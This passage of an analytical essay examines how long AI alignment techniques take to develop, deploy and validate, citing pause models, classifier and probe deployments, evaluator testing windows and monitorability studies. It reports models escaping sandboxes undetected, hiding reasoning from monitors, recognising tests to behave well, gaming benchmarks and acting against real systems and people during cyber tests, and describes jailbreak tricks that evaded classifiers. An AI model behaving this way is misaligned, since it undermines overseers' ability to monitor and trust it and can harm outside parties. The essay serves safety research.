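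Bostrom's fuller model has two phases. In the first, AGI isn't available yet, and researchers have to work with weaker systems. The second begins when a developer could launch AGI and lasts for as long as it chooses to wait. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second phase, because researchers can probe and modify the real system and use it to speed up their work. In the model, safety improves very quickly for a few weeks or months and still quickly for about a year. Progress then slows to roughly its first-phase pace for several years, and after that safety barely improves.

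The best pause in this model usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some versions, it's worth hurrying through the first phase to reach the windfall sooner. The model assumes the windfall, which is plausible if convincing tests require models close to the threshold.

In Gan's scenario, by contrast, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability to safety works best at the very start, where it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. An immediate pause is still best when Gan tests Bostrom's argument by letting safety research become three times as productive by the end of the period. The best start moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models improve, and even then the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

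Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the pause. In Gan's model, state hazard continues while the lab waits, and near the end of the period it is high enough that even a short pause does more harm than good. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. One variant doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause to represent a world made more dangerous by systems close to AGI, but the unreleased system still can't escape or sabotage the work on it. That assumption is optimistic if the system has already crossed the capability threshold. A late pause is much more attractive if the developer can keep the system contained.

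### Imperfect tests and impatient rivals

Bostrom then adds safety tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, and considers seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely. The developer runs a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe would pass four times out of five.

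One test provides useful but limited evidence. The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Several tests can identify a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10 percent from one of 20 percent.

When tests are available, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. In most of the cases Bostrom examines, this rule leads to a short delay, typically a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. The rule is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let a failed test postpone the launch. The model assumes that each result arrives the moment the test is due, so it leaves out the time that testing takes.

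A pause like this covers much of the first developer's own lag. It gives the developer time to validate a method on the system it will release and to finish some of the engineering. It doesn't give rival developers time to adopt the method or legislators time to require it. The optimisation has a single decision-maker who can wait as long as necessary, so it doesn't include adoption lag or follower gaps.

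In a separate discussion of rivals, Bostrom says that a leading developer can use its lead to pause for extra precautions, but that the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A lead of a few months is often shorter than the pause the model recommends. The competitor might agree to stop too, if the case for more safety work is very clear. A government could also extend the pause with a moratorium, though Bostrom worries that this might push development into the military or become permanent. China and the United States might also agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

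Gan's model also simplifies the rival, which appears only as a twelve-month limit on the leader's delay. Whether the rival has adopted any safety measures does not affect the hazard. A companion paper by Gan models competing labs. If a rival could also cause a catastrophe, the hazard would depend on the knowledge in use at both companies, and a finding that the leader kept secret would reduce only part of it.

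### How much the inputs matter

The numbers in both models come from judgment. Gan describes the scenario's magnitudes as "judgments, not estimates", and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers or the formal apparatus. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is especially open to dispute. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent.

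The productivity requirements are not very sensitive to this figure. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25, 10 and 5 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, lowering the cap in proportion, and still gets 0.57 and 0.69. The requirements with a lag are also unchanged, because they depend on how far the final hazard has to fall relative to the cap. The length of the period matters more. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity is 0.50 without a lag and about 0.57 with a six-month lag. As in the deadline models, a fixed lag has less effect when there is more time.

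The weakest input is the estimate of how productive safety research is. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk limits, with outside assessors checking each company, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan then treats those limits as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start. If a year of safety research achieves only half as much as this implies, no plan could meet the cap in time, even without a lag. If half of the early knowledge stops working on stronger models, the safety-first plan needs research to be slightly more productive than Gan assumes, even without a lag.

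With inputs like these, the models can't establish how likely a catastrophe is or how long a pause should last. They are better suited to comparisons, such as how much more productive safety research would have to be to make up for a six-month lag (about a quarter more, in Gan's scenario). Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The lag is easier to study, because developers have already put several alignment techniques into their products, and the dates of both the research and the products are known.

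## How long past alignment techniques took to reach deployed models

Developers have published several alignment and safety techniques and put them into products. The lag between paper and product ranged from zero to almost ten years. The table lists each technique's first paper and its first documented use in a product open to customers.

| Technique | First paper | First documented production use | Interval |
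|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | June 2017 | Default models on OpenAI's API, January 2022 | 55 months |
| Constitution-based training | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 months |
| Probes of internal activity | 2016 | Google's Gemini, by January 2026 | Up to 9 or 10 years |

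In the earlier example, where the threshold is five years away on average, a lag of 55 months would remove 60 percent of the chance of success, and a lag of four months would remove about 6 percent. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on which of these cases a future alignment method would resemble.

Constitution-based training and deliberative alignment have the shortest intervals. In constitution-based training, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, so people rate far fewer of them. In deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of its developer's safety rules and is trained to reason about them before answering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, classes both as feedback from AI, and reports that developers typically combine such feedback with human feedback in one training pipeline. Anthropic and OpenAI already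 had such pipelines, so they could change the source of the feedback without rebuilding everything else. How long either company had worked on its method before publishing is unclear from the dates. OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment appeared about two weeks after the full version of o1.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took much longer. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. The developer trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. The human labor was cheap at that scale, since 5,000 judgments took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage.

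The first three years of this interval did no harm, because OpenAI didn't sell access to a language model until 2020 and so had no such product that needed the method. The work in those years was also partly research rather than just engineering, because researchers still had to find out whether a technique that worked on games would work on language.

By September 2020, OpenAI researchers were using reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve text summaries, and the acknowledgements in their paper suggest how the work had grown. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) thanks colleagues for hiring labellers, training the underlying models, maintaining the computing infrastructure and writing fast low-level code for the chips, and it names the contractors who supplied the data. OpenAI made models trained with the technique the default in its API in January 2022, 16 months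 after this paper.

OpenAI spent most of those 16 months running a beta version of its InstructGPT models, which it deployed in January 2021. Customers' requests to the beta became training material for later versions. Labellers wrote examples of good answers to the requests and ranked the models' attempts. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Deployment and engineering overlapped because the company needed real requests to build a version good enough to become the default.

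The method also had an alignment tax, because training on customers' tasks made the models worse at some academic language tasks. OpenAI worried that developers would be less likely to adopt techniques with this effect. Mixing a small share of the pretraining data into the reinforcement learning largely solved the problem. After that, the method was easy to justify commercially. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and the extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of pretraining.

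The 55 months may still be too short. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement says that the models it made the default in January 2022 were trained on the same human feedback as in its research, but with a "similar but slightly different" method. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the training-data supplier Scale, explains that the later davinci-002 model was trained to imitate human-written answers and highly rated model answers. Its successor, davinci-003, was trained with the full method, reinforcement learning against a reward model, as was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. If only the full method counts, the interval is 65 months.

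OpenAI (2022) had to collect more data for ChatGPT. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. OpenAI ran several rounds of this training. It built ChatGPT on a series of models that had finished training in early 2022, so turning a trained language model into an aligned product took less than a year, even though the method was already five years old.

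### Making classifiers cheap enough to use

An input and output classifier is a separate model that checks what users ask and what the main model answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with one to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. It was harder to build one that could withstand determined attackers without annoying other users.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent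 for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to answer by 23.7 percent.

For a service that handles a million requests a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals, and most users aren't trying to build weapons. The classifier also had to work while the answer was being written, because chatbots display text as they generate it. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict at every word fragment whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful, so that it could cut the answer off partway through. Connecting the classifier to the rest of the system introduced a bug that let users receive up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent jailbreak turned out to exploit this bug.

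Anthropic switched on classifiers of this type for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several decisions that probably helped the company finish within four months. It began preparing the protections before it knew whether its next model would need them, partly because it expected to have to revise them. It initially limited the classifiers to biological weapons, a narrower range of topics than in the research. It also cut false alarms significantly between research and production, and let vetted customers apply for exemptions.

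The four months don't include earlier work, since outsiders attacked Anthropic's prototype in 2024. They also end with a version that the company later rebuilt. Attackers learned to scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of code, or to have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A classifier that saw only the question or only the answer could miss both.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a single classifier read each answer together with its question. Attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the older pair of classifiers, but the single classifier used 50 percent more compute. The team then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, which passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4.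 Adding probes, which reuse numbers the main model has already computed, brought the total reduction to a factor of more than 40. If the older pair added 23.7 percent to the compute used for answering, the new system should add about 1 percent.

The new system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, though only in a shadow deployment, in which it checked requests without blocking any. Cunningham and colleagues say the refusals and computing cost of the 2025 version had limited its use, whereas Sharma and colleagues had presented them as evidence that the system was practical. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a company may accept a 24 percent increase in computing cost to keep one model from helping people make one type of weapon, but not to protect every model it runs. The lag before broad use was closer to a year than to four months.

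### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, for a pattern such as a harmful request. Checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because the main model computes its activations anyway.

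Researchers introduced the simplest kind of probe in 2016 as a tool for studying neural networks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper gives no deployment date, so the interval in the table is an upper limit. The interval is about a year at most if measured from 2025 work that tested probes as misuse monitors that need little compute.

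Much of the work Kramár and colleagues describe went into handling very long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code. In their tests, such a probe missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in long prompts, and a more sophisticated existing design missed 88 percent. Training the more sophisticated probe on long prompts cut its misses to about 1 percent but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted into the chips' memory. The team eventually designed probes that look for the most suspicious short stretch of a prompt. The one they chose for further study missed 3 percent of the long attacks after training only on shorter prompts.

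The developers also had to decide how many false alarms to accept. Cyberattacks are rare and programming questions are common, so a probe with a slightly high false-alarm rate would mostly flag innocent programmers. When Kramár and colleagues set the alarm threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also had the probe pass uncertain cases to a larger model. By their weighted measure, this combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

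The selected probe still missed 42 percent of attacks that another AI had rewritten as stories. The tests covered only what users asked Gemini to do, whereas a monitor for misalignment would have to detect what the model itself was trying to do.

Later work has tested probes on that problem. In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), probes detected sabotage by AI models better than any text monitor that saw only the models' actions, and at a fraction of the cost. The paper recommends probes for every deployment of a potentially risky model and describes developers' existing monitoring as inadequate. But it found that false positives could be a problem in realistic use.

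A monitor that scores well in tests may not make a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier research in which one monitor ranked cases almost perfectly without necessarily identifying the malicious content, and another's interventions made an AI agent less successful. It also notes that monitors can become outdated when a developer updates the model. A developer with a working method may therefore still have to retrain and retest its monitors for each new model. This would add a short lag each time, perhaps just as the company starts using a more capable model internally.

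### Changes before and after pretraining

None of the techniques in the table requires a developer to repeat pretraining. RLHF, constitution-based training and deliberative alignment adjust a pretrained model, while classifiers and probes leave the model unchanged. OpenAI's InstructGPT training used about a fiftieth of the compute of one pretraining run, and a developer can often try a change like this on a model it already has. The table is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to deploy methods that have to act from the start of training.

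Data filtering, which removes dangerous material such as papers on making viruses more harmful from the training data, is the clearest example of a pretraining safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites evidence that filtering can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. But it is hard to do well on datasets as large as those used in pretraining. Filters make mistakes, especially across many languages, and the same biology that helps an attacker also helps vaccine developers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may infer the missing knowledge by combining harmless facts.

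If developers correct a data filter partway through a training run, the model has already learned from data the filter should have removed. OpenAI used some techniques from a group that includes data filtering in the gpt-oss models it released in August 2025, but nobody seems to have published how much time passed between finishing a filtering method and starting a training run that could use it.

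Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a developer starts a pretraining run every twelve months, each run takes four months, and the remaining training and testing take three. A method that acts only after pretraining can be in a product three months after it is ready, if a suitable model is available. A method that acts during pretraining has to wait an average of six months for the next run, so it takes thirteen months on average, or nineteen if it just misses a run.

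The quicker methods may also be shallower. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's behavior without removing its underlying abilities, and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. If safety training likewise leaves a model's underlying aims in place, and a lasting change has to begin in pretraining, the schedule of training runs would set a minimum lag that extra engineers could do little to shorten. A delay just before pretraining, like the one Anthropic has announced, would help with such a method more than an equal delay after it.

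The Forum says that safeguards vary significantly in the time and resources they need, and that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan when to start work on them. Planning ahead could remove much of the delay, provided the developer knows early enough which method it will need.

### Which techniques developers use

The most widespread techniques tend to be the ones that fit easily into existing training. Bengio and colleagues found that almost all developers of the most advanced models use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on a model and train it to resist them. Despite this, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

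The 2026 report also found that developers had made little use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or of formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition. The report appeared in February, a month after Google DeepMind announced its probes in Gemini. The case for monitoring internal activity has grown stronger since then. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that the company runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text.

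This change is narrow, because a probe for cyberattacks detects one kind of request without showing how the model works or what its goals are. In 2025 Anthropic began examining models' internal activity for signs of intent and of awareness of being tested, but that is still far from certifying that a model is safe. Formal verification has had no comparable success. The proofs described by Bengio and colleagues can't handle large models, and they assume that the model will be used under the conditions specified in the proof.

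Several other techniques have been the subject of many papers but have little documented use. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which would avoid the wait for a new pretraining run. But the November 2025 update cites research in which training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum also calls model distillation exploratory. Developers could use it to make specialised models without dangerous skills, such as a medical model that knows little about weapons, but they would then have to build and maintain several models.

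Developers may be using some techniques without outsiders knowing. Researchers have developed ways for AI to help people judge answers that are too difficult to check unaided, which could matter a great deal for systems more capable than their overseers. These methods are only partly reliable, and according to the 2026 report, it isn't publicly known how much developers use them to train their most advanced models.

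### Why the dates can mislead

A short interval between paper and product may only mean that the developer published late. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the full InstructGPT paper, appeared on 4 March 2022, five weeks after the models had become the default and more than a year after the beta began. The lag measured from that paper would be negative. Companies have good reasons to wait until a technique works in a product before describing it, but the wait hides the period that matters here, from a promising internal result to a working system.

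Techniques that never reach a product cause the opposite problem, because they have no end date, so they drop out of the average. Suppose five techniques each take a year to reach a product, while five others have gone four years without reaching one. The average for the finished cases is one year. If all ten have the same constant chance per month of coming into use, the usual estimate of the average wait is the total time waited divided by the number that arrived, which here is (5 × 1 + 5 × 4)/5, or five years. Neither figure is quite right for a method that would align a system at the threshold, because the one-year average leaves out the possibility of a long wait, and the five-year estimate includes techniques that developers ignored because they didn't work well enough.

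An unused technique can also come into use suddenly. In 2020, the same table would have had no production date for probes as safety monitors or for RLHF in a language model.

A technique's first use can be much narrower than safety requires. Claude's classifiers initially covered one type of weapon, and a safeguard on customers' conversations does not protect against an unreleased model running inside the company.

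None of these techniques solved alignment, which is the most important limitation of this evidence. OpenAI called its InstructGPT models "far from fully aligned or fully safe", and the classifiers and Gemini's probes target malicious users, not misaligned AI. RLHF also made the product more useful, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to finish the work. Developers would lack that incentive for a method whose only benefit was preventing a future catastrophe, at least until customers or governments demanded it.

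The next technique could reach deployment faster. AlphaEvolve, an AI system, found one of the better probe designs for Kramár and colleagues, and a company that believed it was close to the threshold might give the work more people and computing power than RLHF had. But if the method changed how a model forms its aims during pretraining, the company would still have to train a new model.

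## How long validation takes

A developer can test a finished model in days or weeks, but the results cover only that model and those tests. An alignment method has to work on models stronger than any that exist today, which researchers can only infer from weaker models. This part of validation takes longer and may never finish.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a method that has worked on n successive generations of models will work on the next. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes it is 5/6, or 83 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 98 successes in a row, or more than 24 years with a new generation every three months. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the method's success rate stays the same across generations. The main worry about alignment is that a method will stop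 working at some level of capability, perhaps because models become good enough at deceiving their testers.

A good theory of why an alignment method works could replace much of the time spent testing it. Engineers who understand steel don't need to watch dozens of bridges stay up before they trust the next one. AI safety has no comparable theory. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether stronger AI systems would try to escape human control. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. Without agreement on what evidence would be enough, developers have no obvious point at which to stop testing.

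Developers therefore rely on their experience with older models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites this experience as one of several reasons to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models. The report also acknowledges that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make older models a poor guide, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Bostrom's model of safety tests avoids the first problem because the developer in it tests the system it plans to launch.

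### Days or weeks before release

Outside evaluators usually get much less time to test a model than the developer's own staff. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published testing times, mostly from developers' system cards (the safety documents released with a model) and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with human spot checks and corrections. The list omits the many models with no disclosed testing time, so it may not be typical of the industry.

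| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
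| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluation methods, and an industry standard called AEF-1 gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR came closest to that with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had less than a sixth of the recommended time for Claude Opus 4.6.

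METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024, so the figures don't show a steady decline from that year. But models have since become harder to test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. Evaluators could do some of that work before a model arrives, but only if they can guess which experiments the model will require.

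In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, as before (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several groups often share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. Better tests also cost more. A developer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing windows are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

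Longer access would fix some of these problems, but it helps much less if a model can detect when it is being tested, which Chan said models are learning to do. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a test catches 90 percent of misaligned models. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 50 to about 9 percent. If half of all misaligned models detect the test and behave well, a pass lowers it only to about 35 percent. Repeating the test for months would not lower the chance below 33 percent, because those models pass every time. Evaluators would need a different kind of test, which would take research to develop.

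Evaluators can also overlook evidence they already have. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in February and found the incident in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. An extra month of testing in January would have produced more transcripts without fixing the problem, which was that nobody had read the right ones.

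Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm, which slows validation further. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume.

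### What outside reviewers could conclude

A review of a developer's whole safety argument can draw on more evidence than a few days of testing can. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

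Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Based on material left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

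This is a useful conclusion about the July models, but it will stop holding as capabilities grow. A developer deciding whether to rely on an alignment method when systems become capable of serious damage needs evidence about the method itself, and the review found little that would apply to such systems.

Deeper access didn't remove the uncertainty either. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible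 interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other experts can't fully check METR's reasoning and other developers can't learn much from it.

Both reviews of the August report concerned Anthropic's models as of 15 July. They appeared on 20 October and 5 November, 14 and 16 weeks later. Part of each delay came before the reviewers could start, since Anthropic took a month to publish the report. Earlier reviews were also delayed. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report from February. If a developer finishes a stronger model every three months, a review that takes sixteen weeks always describes an older model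 than the latest one.

### Methods that stop working as models change

A method that passes its tests today may fail on the next model. Developers often have one AI monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. This works only if the monitored model needs to write down its plans and doesn't disguise them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

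In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. They tested models before release, so their results cover some of the newest systems.

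凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a test in which models had to solve maths problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model had solved problems that would take the student more than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

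The researchers also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of its runs. If it refused about equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in roughly 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one. A newer model from an undisclosed developer escaped undetected in 32 percent of the attempts it carried out in that sandbox, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

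These results don't show that models are hiding plans from their developers. The researchers gave explicit instructions to escape and turned off Mythos's safeguards, and the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. But a developer that had validated a reasoning monitor on models from early 2026 could no longer assume it would work on GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitoring as more important than ever because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

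Some validation has to be repeated for each new model. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every three months, starts using it immediately, and takes a month to check the old safeguards on it. The developer then spends a third of its time using a model whose safeguards nobody has checked. It can avoid this by waiting for each check to finish, but then each model arrives a month later than a less careful competitor's.

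Even an unchanged safeguard needs regular checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. When the company disclosed the gap, it also revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The same post notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Detecting anything new will require replacement tests.

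*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an assumption stops being true. For a reasoning monitor, one assumption might be that the model can't solve problems above a certain difficulty without writing down its steps. A developer could test that in an afternoon on each new model and repeat the full validation only if the assumption no longer holds.

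### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives independent evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

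Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Continuous access would let evaluators begin before a model is finished, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued for testing during training. Evaluators who already know the company's systems would also lose less time when a new model arrives. They might have experiments ready in advance, such as those Apollo had no time to develop for Claude Opus 4.6.

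The proposal also covers whether current alignment techniques are likely to keep working on more capable models. Evaluators could learn a lot about this by asking staff, for example, which techniques they expect to fail and whether replacements will be ready in 3, 6 and 12 months. If the company's researchers expect their reasoning monitor to become unreliable in six months and its replacement to take twelve, the company would have to hold back its models or run them with weaker oversight for six months. Employees may be too optimistic about their own projects, but evaluators who ask every quarter can compare earlier answers with what happened.

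Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do the job. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it shares a research centre with some of them, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. These objections are serious if METR is treated as a regulator, but weaker if it is used as a source of information, since a single employee found real weaknesses in three weeks. But finding a weakness shortens the lag only if the company fixes it, and an evaluator without authority can't force it to. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take unresolved problems to the company's board and, in especially serious cases, to the government.

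Even full access leaves some questions open. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Those levels concern deception by people, and ruling out deception by the model may be harder still.

### How much time developers have set aside

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights first. He calls six weeks very substantial, given how close the competing American companies are. A commenter on the post said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

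Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. This is much shorter than six weeks because the six-week figure is how much later one training run begins. During those weeks Anthropic continues its other research with its existing models, so the January run can use better methods than a November run could have. Most of the progress that would have followed the earlier start therefore happens anyway.

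In the earlier example with a lag of 1.5 years, moving the threshold back by six weeks raised the chance of success from 28.5 to 29.2 percent. Moving it back by three days would add less than 0.05 percentage points. The delay could help more by shortening the lag, since a pretraining method that is ready in December can now go into this model instead of the next one.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. In his optimistic case, AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the level he worries about, so the waits would delay it by at most 84 days in total.

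The actual effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and 60-day waits would delay it by 126 days. The effect accumulates because the wait applies to every new frontier model, unlike the single pretraining delay.

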